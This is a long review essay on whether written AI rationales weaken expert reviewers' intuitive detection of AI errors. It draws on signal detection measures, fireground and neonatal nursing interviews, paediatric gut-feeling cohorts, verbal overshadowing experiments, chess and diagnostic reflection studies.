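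So advice can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Participants were looking for themes, not the AI's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that rationales make people flag fewer AI errors. Task knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion, and Benk and Miller also conclude from this that experts are as susceptible as novices. But their participants were lay people, which makes this weak evidence about experts.

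A longer rationale could also move the criterion the other way, because it contains more claims to doubt and a wary reader might flag more. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Accuracy*, with language models as the reviewers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, some containing a planted error, against customer reviews. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the accompanying account of the checking was. But in the most affected model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. Two of the five models barely changed. The models could always see the review that exposed each error, so the task required no tacit knowledge, and people may react differently.

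The last mechanism is social pressure. The radiologist still sees the oddity and privately doubts the verdict, but has to justify an override to colleagues with only "it looks wrong" when the tool lists five reasons for its verdict. If so, overrides should fall while private suspicion stays the same, and they should recover if the hospital lets reviewers flag a scan without giving a reason. The people in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed were clearly willing to reject advice, but research participants seldom have to defend a decision to a head of department. Grove and Meehl would welcome some of this reluctance, since they regard an override with no stated fact behind it as a poor bet.

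### How a rationale could help

A rationale can also help the reviewer catch an error. If one step says that the midline has not shifted and the radiologist can see that it has, the radiologist can spot a mistake that a bare "no bleed" would have hidden. Chen, Liao and colleagues observed that participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the right answer, knew of a limitation in the AI, or disagreed with the features that the explanation emphasised. Only the last of these needs an explanation, and it also needs a reader who knows enough to disagree and is willing to check. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite work suggesting that people weigh the effort of examining an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI.

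A rationale may also mention something the reviewer overlooked. Suppose one step dismisses a small bright spot as calcium. The radiologist, who had not seen the spot, looks again and decides it is blood. The step was wrong, but it raised the reviewer's sensitivity. Finally, a rationale can help by making routine cases quicker to check, if the reviewer spends the time saved on strange ones. But a rationale takes longer to read than a bare verdict, so it saves time only if it replaces a slower check.

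*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language modestly improved decisions overall, raising the odds of a correct one by about 16%, with gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons. The hypothesis was that explanations would help because a rationale lets people examine the logic of the advice, when they might otherwise judge it by how well it fits their prior intuitions. The suppression worry is about almost exactly this shift away from intuition, and whether the shift helps or harms decisions depends on how good the intuitions are.

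Part of the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases instead of 69.9%. In signal detection terms, their false alarm rate (how often they rejected correct advice) fell from about 30% to 25%. That could reflect better sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, or a higher criterion, meaning they were less willing to reject advice of either kind. When most of the advice is correct, people who accept more of it will make more correct decisions overall, even if they catch fewer errors.

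### Telling the mechanisms apart

Researchers comparing a rationale with a bare verdict can calculate d' and c for each, but reporting c alone would be misleading. In the 10,000-output example, c rises from 0.64 to 0.89 when sensitivity falls, even though the false alarm rate stays at 5%. This happens because c is measured from a midpoint that moves with sensitivity.

Reviewers should also rate how suspicious each case looks before they decide whether to flag it. Researchers can use the ratings to compare failures with sound outputs at many possible cut-offs, and to see whether an expert was suspicious of a case but didn't flag it. The study can then vary the type of failure and the order in which reviewers see the material, and track their eye movements.

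| Mechanism | Main change expected | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Lower d', mostly for faint cues | Experts look at the cue but explain it away; the loss shrinks if they judge the case before reading |
| Attention | Lower d' for features the rationale omits | Experts never look at the cue; they catch more failures in the features it names |
| Step-by-step reading | Lower d' for odd combinations | The loss remains even when experts look at the whole case |
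| Confidence | Higher criterion | Catches and false alarms both fall; suspicion ratings still separate failures from sound outputs equally well |
| Missing reason | Higher criterion for overrides | Suspicion ratings don't change; overrides recover when nobody asks for a reason |

The table draws cleaner distinctions than the theory supports. If a rationale makes every scan look slightly more normal, whether the AI's output is sound or a failure, the calculated criterion will rise and d' will stay the same, even though what changed was how the scans looked. This distinction matters less to a hospital than to a psychologist, because telling reviewers to flag more often would still correct the problem.

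How a study scores catches also affects whether it can measure intuition. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* plants errors in written reasoning and asks participants both whether there is an error and which step contains it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues checked whether a model that rejected a bad recommendation had named the requirement that the recommendation broke. These checks guard against lucky guesses, but they would also exclude a correct flag from a radiologist who can't explain it. A study of expert intuition needs to include some failures in which every written step is true, and to count unexplained flags as catches. The false alarm rate then shows how much of the success came from indiscriminate flagging.

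The other difficulty is the small number of failures. If a reviewer catches all ten failures in a batch, z(catch rate) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction, which adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of failures, giving 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. But no correction can make up for having only ten failures. In the example, catches drop from 6.4 to 4.4, and a reviewer whose ability never changed could easily vary by two catches from one batch to the next. Researchers therefore need many reviewers or many planted failures, but planting more makes failures less rare, which may change how people review.

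## Field studies of experts who sense that something is wrong

Researchers who study house fires and sick babies can't plant failures, as researchers can when testing whether people catch AI errors. Much of what they know about expert unease therefore comes from interviews after the emergency is over. A few medical studies provide stronger evidence because they had doctors write down their hunches before anyone knew the outcome.

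### Recognition on the fireground

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult or unusual incidents. They let each officer tell the whole story before asking any questions. Then they put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed, and which options had come to mind, at each moment when the officer could have acted differently.

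The 32 incidents contained 156 of these decision points. The researchers coded 127 of them (81%) as cases where the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do. They coded 11 as cases where the commander had to invent a course of action, and 18 (just under 12%) as cases where the commander weighed options against each other. The report's discussion gives this last number as 16.

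Eight of the 18 came from a single fire that burned for a week at an oil pumping station. The chiefs of the small-town fire departments who fought it had never seen anything like it, so despite their experience they had to deliberate as beginners do. They spent two days unsure what to do, spent the third planning, and eventually brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size.

The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks. Commanders rarely felt they had made a decision, and interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternative that made a moment count as a decision point. The team also did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same moment the same way. They studied how commanders decide and did not score whether the decisions were good.

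### The recognition-primed model, step by step

In the model that Klein and his team built from these interviews, a commander arrives and notices cues such as the colour of the smoke and the layout of the building. These cues match a prototype, a general type of fire built up in memory from many similar ones. According to Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, the commander learns from the match which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people typically do. If the typical action looks straightforward, the commander orders it, and imagines how it would play out only when something about the match seems doubtful.

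In one rescue, the commander went through most of these steps in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a motorway sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander considered ways to secure her one at a time, without comparing them with each other. He thought first of the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and he pictured the danger of turning her over. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reasons, then thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which buckles from behind, and ordered it.

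The belt was too big for the woman because it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. She slid out of it, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. Recognition quickly produces an action that seems workable, but the imagined test catches only the problems that the expert thinks to imagine. The order in which experts consider ideas also matters a great deal if they take the first one that passes. A radiologist who reads "no bleed" and five reasons for it may test the tool's idea before having one of their own.

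The most relevant part of the model for detecting failures is what happens when an expectation fails. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. He went up, felt it himself and ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues remark that nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like, and that firefighters learn it by walking on roofs that are spongy and roofs that aren't.

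When this happens, the expert switches from matching to diagnosing. Klein describes the firefighter as building a story that explains the evidence and replacing it when new evidence doesn't fit. Diagnosis can also go wrong. Klein reviewed 25 decisions labelled as poor and traced most of them to inexperience and a smaller number to missing information. In the remaining cases, the decision maker had all the information needed but explained each clue away.

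The lieutenant who pulled his crew out before the floor collapsed is the study's best-known example of a failed expectation. The water had too little effect, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet, because the main fire was in the basement below. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers inferred that the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect had alarmed him. His was one of only three decision points in the study at which a mismatch prompted the change of plan. The study therefore provides much evidence that commanders recognise familiar situations, but very little about how well they detect that something is wrong.

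### Nurses and sick newborns

Klein's company used the same kind of interview, which it called the critical decision method, with nurses in neonatal intensive care. These nurses sometimes suspect an infection before a laboratory test confirms it. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes a case in which two nurses saw the same signs and read them differently.

An experienced nurse was training a newer colleague when she walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly looked slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The trainee told her that the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse suspected the baby was ill and fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at once and ordered cultures to test for bacteria. The baby was developing sepsis,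 a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee had noticed the temperature falling over four readings, but she had turned up the heat in the incubator because she thought the baby was getting cold.

To draw out cues like these, the interviewers ask what the nurse saw and heard at each point, and then ask hypothetical questions about the same events. They avoid asking "why?". According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team planned to condense the interviews into a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have both experienced and novice nurses judge whether it was valid and useful. The team hoped to use the results in training.

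Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, shows what such training material looks like. She interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills between 20% and 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs are hard to use because nearly every premature baby shows some of them at some point. Nursing textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones. Militello divided the interviews into 117 moments at which a nurse's view of the baby changed, counted the cues present at each, and arranged them in a framework for teaching:

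- With one or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, the nurse begins to suspect the disease and looks for more.
- With two or more early bowel signs plus signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, the nurse usually calls a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- With any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, the nurse calls a doctor immediately.

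The nurses could therefore put much of what had passed for intuition into words, given two hours with a skilled interviewer. Their knowledge is less tacit than their reputation suggests, though a nurse who can reconstruct her cues afterwards may still be unaware of them at the bedside. The framework also lists "Look of the baby" among its signs of infection, a cue that the interviews identified but did not turn into instructions a beginner could follow.

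Militello reports no test of whether nurses taught with the framework catch more cases. She was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five newer ones. All the newer nurses had at least two years in nursing, which she suggests may be long enough to learn the signs. If so, useful expertise in a single disease may develop much faster than the fire commanders' 23 years would suggest.

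### Noticing as reinterpretation

*Problem detection* uses cases like these to argue that the hard part of noticing a problem is seeing something as a discrepancy in the first place. Klein and colleagues reached this conclusion after reviewing more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interview projects and conducting eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They were arguing against an older account by the researcher David Cowan, in which small discrepancies pile up until they cross a threshold and a person notices a problem. The trainee could see the baby's mottled skin and had recorded the falling temperature, but she lacked a second interpretation, sepsis, that would have connected these facts.

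In terms of Klein's data-frame theory, detecting a subtle problem and changing frames may be the same act. An absence can prompt the change. In the 1991 Gulf War, a naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired a missile towards his ship. He prepared his defences, but noticed that no other ship in the area was reporting the missile and correctly concluded that there probably wasn't one.

The same freedom to reinterpret can mislead an expert. In another case, a large newborn was pale, sweating and shaky, and the nurse suspected low blood sugar. A quick test gave a reading between 45 and 90, which was acceptable. She repeated the test several times and still distrusted the result, until a laboratory test gave 25. She was right, but if the laboratory had reported 60, she would seem to have been refusing to accept evidence. Klein and colleagues suspect that experts are especially prone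 to this kind of fixation because they are better at explaining away facts that don't fit. In control-room studies they cite, the people who spotted the problem were often newcomers to the situation.

They also predict that people who receive a computer's appraisal of a situation will be slower to notice early signs of trouble than people who have to build their own picture, which is close to the suppression claim. In support, they cite earlier experiments in which people missed flaws in a machine's recommendation, though those experiments did not isolate the effect of written reasons. The 1988 fireground report had instead predicted that aids offering options would go unused or worsen decisions under time pressure, while aids improving a person's grasp of the situation would help.

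An AI rationale can tell the radiologist something new about the scan, but it also supplies a finished appraisal of it. We can't tell from the interviews which effect is larger, because they didn't include a comparison of experts with and without such help.

### What the interviews leave out

An expert who missed every warning sign has no hunch to recount, and experts are unlikely to remember the many hunches that came to nothing. Militello did better than most by also asking the nurses in her study for a case in which their suspicion was wrong and a case that they had missed or mistaken for something else. But one example of each isn't enough to calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate, because nobody knows how many babies the examples were drawn from.

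Interviews also can't establish what caused a judgement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, while the researchers thought he had noticed a mismatch, and his account couldn't show which explanation was right. A nurse who knows that the baby had sepsis may remember its skin as more mottled than it seemed at the time. Klein's team knew the classic objection, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, that people often can't report what influenced them. The team replied that it had asked commanders what they saw and heard, and that commanders firmly rejected its suggestions that they had compared options. This is a fair answer to the concern that the interviewers led the commanders, but knowing the outcome could still have changed what the commanders remembered. Both the 1988 report and *Problem detection* therefore present the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

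### Hunches written down in advance

In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) analysed records of 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders with an acute illness, and could count both misses and false alarms. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Twenty-one of the children later went into hospital with a serious infection.

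Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these children had a serious infection. The doctor had reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in two of those six cases, and also for 44 children who had no serious infection. Acting on every gut feeling could have prevented two of the six misses, with 22 false alarms for each miss prevented. The chance of serious infection was about 0.2% in the whole group and 4.4% when the doctor had a gut feeling, which is still far too low to justify sending every such child to hospital. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and careful instructions to the parents.

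Some of the doctors' intuition came from parents. When parents felt that their child's illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor would report a gut feeling were 36 times higher (95% confidence interval 12 to 107). The researchers had told doctors that a parent's behaviour could be a source of such feelings. The recorded features together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest may include tacit knowledge, but it will also include differences between doctors and noise.

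A larger study in England was less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children who went to a general practice with a cough and a respiratory infection. Doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others (odds ratio 2.47). After the researchers adjusted for the child's age and for recorded signs such as wheezing, the ratio fell to 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). Gut feeling was also unrelated to whether children came back with worse symptoms.

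*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) covers 162 feverish children at a children's emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 23 of the 46, and with about 19 of the other 116. The feeling was about three times as common for children with a serious infection. The researchers describe it as not significantly predictive, which is confusing because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.9 to 5.1 and so excludes 1, which would mean no difference. They seem to mean that the feeling is too weak a signal to use by itself.

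The table compares the three studies using the signal detection measures. The catch rates, false alarm rates and d' values were calculated from the published counts.

| Setting | Children | Share with the outcome | Share with a gut feeling | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, all children | 3,890 | 0.5% | 3% | 62% | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| Flanders, judged not seriously ill | 3,369 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 33% | 1.3% | 1.8 |
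| England, hospital within 30 days | 8,377 | 0.9% | 20% | 38% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Riga emergency department | 162 | 28% | 26% | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |

The figure of 1.8 depends on six children. It would be 2.2 if doctors had sensed trouble in one more of them, and 1.3 if they had sensed it in one fewer.

### Why the cohorts disagree

A family doctor often knows the child and can tell when a usually noisy toddler has gone quiet, but Urbane and colleagues point out that the doctors in Riga had mostly never met their patients. The study's sample also skewed towards sicker children, because families waiting for blood tests had more time to take part and most mildly ill children had gone to a separate part of the department. This made the doctors' task harder, since very sick children are more difficult to distinguish from fairly sick children than from well ones.

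The outcomes also differed. In Flanders a child counted as a case only after at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection that met set criteria, and 12 of the 21 had pneumonia visible on an X-ray. In England any admission for a respiratory infection counted, and bronchiolitis, viral wheeze and croup made up about two fifths of the diagnoses. A doctor can hardly sense an illness that develops three weeks after the appointment. When Turnbull and colleagues counted only admissions within seven days, the odds ratio rose to 4.20 before adjustment and 1.62 after it. The adjusted interval, from 0.83 to 3.14, is consistent with anything from no effect to a sizeable one.

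English doctors also seem to have understood the question more broadly, since they answered yes for one child in five. Turnbull and colleagues tried a definition closer to the Belgian one by looking at the 3% of children whom doctors rated as only mildly ill but still had a gut feeling about. The odds ratio was 1.26, with an interval reaching up to 4.13. The Belgian counts give a ratio of about 38, so the looser definition can't explain the whole gap.

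How doctors acted on their gut feelings may have biased the two primary care studies in opposite directions. English doctors prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and to 26% of the others. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, correct gut feelings would have looked like false alarms, although Turnbull and colleagues cite studies suggesting that antibiotics do little to prevent admission. In Flanders, doctors more often referred the children they were uneasy about, so hospitals tested those children more and had more chances to find a serious infection.

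Adjustment matters most for the detection claim because it tests whether a hunch adds information beyond the wheeze, temperature and laboured breathing that the doctor has already recorded. If the doctor's unease came from the wheeze, adjusting for the wheeze removes the link between that unease and hospital admission. In the English study, the children who prompted hunches were more likely to end up in hospital, so the result doesn't show that hunches are worthless. But the detection claim requires hunches that draw on something the expert can't state, and after adjustment Turnbull and colleagues found no good evidence of that. They suspect that doctors use gut feeling in place of signs they could check directly.

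One limitation of the English result is that doctors answered the question about gut feeling at the end of a form, after recording dozens of symptoms and signs. By then, they may have identified the reason for a vague unease or stopped feeling it.

The Riga findings support the same conclusion as the English ones. Of the 23 sick children whom doctors correctly worried about, 21 had at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. The other two had no obvious warning sign. Those two, and the two in Flanders whom doctors had judged not seriously ill, are the only four children in these cohorts who provide evidence that doctors detected something they could not have put on a form.

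Experience made less difference than the fire stories suggest. In Flanders, senior doctors reported gut feelings less often than junior ones, and theirs were no more accurate. In Riga, a gut feeling from a qualified paediatrician was a stronger sign of infection than one from a trainee, with likelihood ratios of 4.9 and 2.4. But the paediatricians caught only 39% of the infections, compared with 61% for the trainees. Their d' values were close, at about 1.1 and 0.9, while the criterion was about 0.8 for the paediatricians and 0.2 for the trainees. So the paediatricians differed mostly in needing more evidence before they reported a gut feeling. Each group saw only 23 infected children, too few to conclude much from the small difference in d'.

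Intuition may be more useful as one item on a checklist than as an alternative to it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for primary care that treats a child as low risk only if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, between the ages of one and two and a half, no diarrhoea. A gut feeling, which the doctor doesn't have to explain, therefore rules out low risk just as a high temperature does. The rule catches 97% of serious infections, with a false alarm rate of 13%.

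Doctors don't always act on such feelings, even when no machine output conflicts with them. In Flanders, doctors did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, although for four of those nine they had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong. In *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020) list not using gut feeling among the influences on when seriously ill children reach hospital, and call for a mandate to attend to gut feeling.

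## Experiments that make experts verbalise or deliberate

Putting a case into words might weaken a person's impression of it, as the long form may have weakened the English doctors' gut feelings. Psychologists have studied this possibility in the laboratory since 1990, mostly using faces.

### Describing a robber

In the original experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, half of them spent five minutes writing a detailed description of the robber's face while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight faces. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) reports that 64% of the people who had not described the robber chose correctly, compared with 38% of those who had. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler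 named this effect verbal overshadowing.

Other researchers sometimes struggled to repeat the result, and one critic suggested that it arose because journals published only positive findings. A large group of laboratories then reran the experiment, following a plan fixed in advance, and published the outcome in *Registered Replication Report* (2014). When participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, describing him made them 4 percentage points less likely to pick him. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) admits he approved this plan without noticing that it changed the original timing. The laboratories ran a second round with the description 20 minutes after the video and just before the lineup, and the gap grew to 16 points, compared with about 25 in 1990.

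Verbal overshadowing is real, but a modest change in procedure removes most of it. The two rounds differed both in how long people waited before describing the face and in how soon afterwards they had to choose, so we can't tell which interval made the difference. If the harm comes from describing something just before deciding, a radiologist who has to write down grounds for overriding the AI would be at risk. If it comes from describing something seen a while ago, the radiologist would be fairly safe, because the scan is still on the screen.

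The type of error also changed. In 1990, people who described the robber made more wrong identifications and more often said he was not in the lineup. In the replications, only the "not present" answers increased. This may be partly because describers adopted a stricter criterion for picking anyone. But the experiment can't distinguish a stricter criterion from a weaker memory, because the robber was in every lineup and so it didn't measure how often describers would correctly reject a lineup of innocent people.

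### Two accounts of the harm

Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, set out the two main explanations. According to the recoding interference account, describing a face creates a second, cruder memory of it. A witness who writes "slanted eyes" later relies partly on that phrase, which fits many faces. According to the processing shift account, the original memory survives, but describing the face gets the witness into the habit of examining features one at a time. The witness then does the same at the lineup, although people recognise faces better by taking in the whole.

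Some evidence favours recoding interference. People recognised a face less well when experimenters pushed them to describe it as fully as possible, even when unsure, and the harm shrank when experimenters told them to write only what they were confident about. In those experiments, people who wrote more accurate descriptions also recognised the face more often, but other studies found no such link. In one experiment, describing a different face, such as a parent's, also made people worse at recognising the target. A general shift to feature-by-feature processing can explain that result, but a poor description of the target can't.

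Hatano and colleagues tried to defend recoding interference by training a small neural network to recognise simple drawn faces and label their features. The labels were too coarse to tell all the faces apart. For example, large and small slanted eyes had the same label. The network processed pictures and words in a single shared layer, with no separate modes to switch between. It still reproduced the result with the unrelated face, and it sometimes showed no link between the accuracy of a description and recognition. The model shows that recoding interference could explain these findings, but not that it does so in people.

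The two accounts differ on whether a radiologist reviewing a scan can recover by looking at it again. If a crude description has interfered with the radiologist's memory of the scan, a second look should repair most of the damage. If the radiologist has shifted to checking features one by one, a second look may not help, because it will be piecemeal too. Under the processing shift account, the words also don't have to describe the scan accurately, or even be about that scan. Reading five written steps might therefore be enough to cause a shift, but none of these experiments tested reading.

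### Fencers, wine drinkers and mushroom sorters

Almost everyone is an expert at recognising faces, but few people have much vocabulary for describing them. Professional experts are often trained both to recognise and to describe what they see. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues tested whether this training protects experts' recognition when they have to describe what they saw. Their 92 adult participants had either never fenced, fenced twice a week as a hobby, or taught or competed at a high level. Participants watched a fencing sequence of about three seconds four times. For the next five minutes, half described it in writing and half searched for hidden words. All of them then had to pick out the sequence from among three variations of it. They went through this procedure seven times, with a different sequence each time.

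Describing the sequence raised the novices' recognition from 70% to 90%, probably because it made them break the movements down and attend to each one. It lowered the hobby fencers' recognition from 93% to 81%. The experts scored 97% without describing the sequence and 96% after doing so.

The expert result is reassuring but not conclusive. Experts got almost everything right, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a modest loss, and each group had only 15 experts. A harder test, in which experts who gave no description got perhaps three quarters of the answers right, would be more relevant to a radiologist looking for something faint.

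The pattern matches an earlier study of 107 adults by Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*. The participants tasted a red wine, spent four minutes describing it or solving a crossword, and then tasted four wines, one of which was the original. They rated their confidence that each was the same wine from 1 to 7, and their score was

rating of the original wine − average rating of the other three

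Describing the wine lowered this score only for people who drank red wine regularly but had little or no formal training. People who rarely drank red wine did slightly better after describing it, though this could have been chance, and trained experts were unaffected. The regular drinkers and the experts had fairly similar experience, with about seven occasions a month for the regular drinkers and ten for the experts. But on a four-point test of wine knowledge, the experts averaged 3.8 and the regular drinkers 1.9.

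Melcher and Schooler conclude that describing does harm when a person's perceptual skill exceeds their vocabulary. Their correlations fit this. Among participants who did the crossword, frequent red wine drinkers were better at recognising the wine, but scores on the knowledge test didn't predict success. Among those who described the wine, test scores predicted success and drinking frequency didn't. Describing the wine apparently made people rely on what they could say about it instead of what they could taste.

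A later study complicates the idea that vocabulary protects experts. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* reports that 24 experts remembered the smell of wines better than 24 novices did, but that the experts' memory was unrelated to how well they could name smells. Their advantage seems to lie in perception. This mildly supports the detection claim, since it suggests that even experts with an elaborate vocabulary know things their vocabulary doesn't capture.

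People who choose to take wine courses may differ from other drinkers in many ways, so Melcher and Schooler also tried to create the two kinds of expertise from scratch. Some students spent about 40 minutes sorting photographs of mushrooms, with feedback on each answer but no explanation. Others watched a lecture on mushroom parts and their names. All the students then looked at a new mushroom for ten seconds and had to recognise another photograph of the same species three minutes later. Among the students who had practised sorting, 42% of those who had not described the mushroom succeeded, compared with 27% of those who had.

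The lecture had less consistent effects. In one experiment, describing the mushroom seemed to hurt these students too. Their success was 37% with a description and 47% without, though this difference could have been chance. In another, the researchers pressed the students to take notes, and their success was 54% with a description and 33% without. Only the second experiment gave clear evidence that the effect of describing depended on how students had trained. The mushroom studies therefore support the idea that untaught perception is vulnerable, but it is less clear from them how much teaching is needed to protect it.

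The wine and mushroom studies also found harm only on the first test, not when participants repeated the task. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people may learn to switch between words and perceptions. If so, verbal overshadowing would matter little to a reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day. The fencing study casts some doubt on this, because the effect of describing did not change significantly over its seven rounds, although the hobby fencers improved slightly towards the end.

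### Reviewers whose eye outruns their vocabulary

Nobody in these experiments was checking AI output, but the results suggest that requiring reviewers to explain every rejection could do more harm to those who learned from examples than to those with formal training. A person who approves or rejects AI-generated images all day, and learns only whether a supervisor agreed, gets much the same training as the mushroom sorters. So does a factory inspector who learned to spot bad welds by handling thousands of them and now checks an AI tool's judgements. Both may become very good at noticing that something is wrong without learning to say what it is.

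Radiologists look more like the wine experts, because they learn a shared technical vocabulary and use it in written reports. But that vocabulary describes diseases and anatomy, and a radiologist may have no words for how a particular AI tool goes wrong. A reviewer who is an expert on brain bleeds can therefore be comparable to a hobby fencer in their knowledge of the tool's mistakes.

However, perception and vocabulary may often develop together. *Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) studied "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at identifying faces. They were better than ordinary participants both at describing faces for someone else to identify and at identifying faces from descriptions. This is encouraging for reviewers with exceptional visual skill, but their descriptions may still leave out some of what they see.

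### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

Herbert Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson distinguished saying thoughts aloud as they occur from explaining them. Thinking aloud adds little to what a person is already doing, but explaining a choice requires finding reasons for it, and those reasons may not have played any part in the choice. A reviewer who has to explain a choice might settle for the answer that is easiest to defend instead of looking for the best one.

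Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled many studies in a 2011 meta-analysis and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, while having to describe or explain their thinking tended to improve performance. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) also suggests that thinking aloud is harmless. In its two studies, with 201 participants in total, people who thought aloud did as well on trick questions as people who worked in silence.

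These findings ease one doubt about the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, in which people began thinking aloud and reading AI explanations at the same moment. Thinking aloud probably did not cause the overreliance in that study. But people can work out trick questions in words. Someone who explains each step of a puzzle may notice a mistake, whereas someone who tries to explain why a face looks familiar has no steps to check. The benefit of explaining in the meta-analysis is therefore compatible with the harm in the robbery study, and whether a reviewer can expect benefit or harm depends on the kind of failure.

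### Chess players with more time

Experts can deliberate without describing anything. Chess is convenient for studying this because strong computer programs can judge the quality of each move. According to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), Moxley and colleagues gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think before choosing a move. The players did better when they thought for longer.

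*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) studied 34 players and found that the effect of extra time depended on skill. Players below the top level chose better moves when they had more time, especially in tactical positions, where there is an immediate threat or opportunity. The strongest group, whose ratings averaged about 2,500, chose equally good moves with and without time pressure, so extra time did them no measurable harm. But each skill group had only about ten players, so a small gain or loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

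In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 92 somewhat weaker players. For each of four positions, a player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and another four minutes to calculate and decide on the best move. Players kept their first move in only about 37% of cases.

Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, and they report no significant effects in the differences between the two phases' scores. But their averages suggest that thinking helped. Experts' ratings of the moves rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it, and the computer's scores also improved. Most of the improvement in the experts' ratings was in tactical positions (2.22 to 3.11) rather than in positions that called for long-term planning (2.41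 to 2.75).

Even if deliberation clearly helped chess players, that would not show that it helps reviewers. A chess player can work out the reply to a move and discover that it loses a piece, but a radiologist with a vague sense that a scan looks wrong may have nothing comparable to calculate. Extra time would help the radiologist only if it led to another look at the scan or another possible diagnosis.

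### Reflection in medical diagnosis

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a structured procedure that Silvia Mamede and colleagues devised for taking a second look at a diagnosis. A physician reads a case, gives a first diagnosis, and then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that should be present if it is right but are not. The physician then thinks of alternative diagnoses and repeats these steps for each.

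This procedure is much closer to what oversight requires than asking someone to describe a face. The physician has to search for missing findings, which are among the hardest anomalies to notice. The physician also commits to a diagnosis before starting the analysis, so the first impression stays on record even if the physician abandons it after the analysis. Two reviews cited in the paper rank the procedure among the most effective and consistently successful ways of improving diagnostic accuracy.

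Not every trial has found a benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose fictional cases from first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version made them more accurate. Students may not know enough to generate good alternatives, in which case the result is weak evidence about experienced doctors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* treats it as an open question whether training doctors to watch for their own biases reduces errors.

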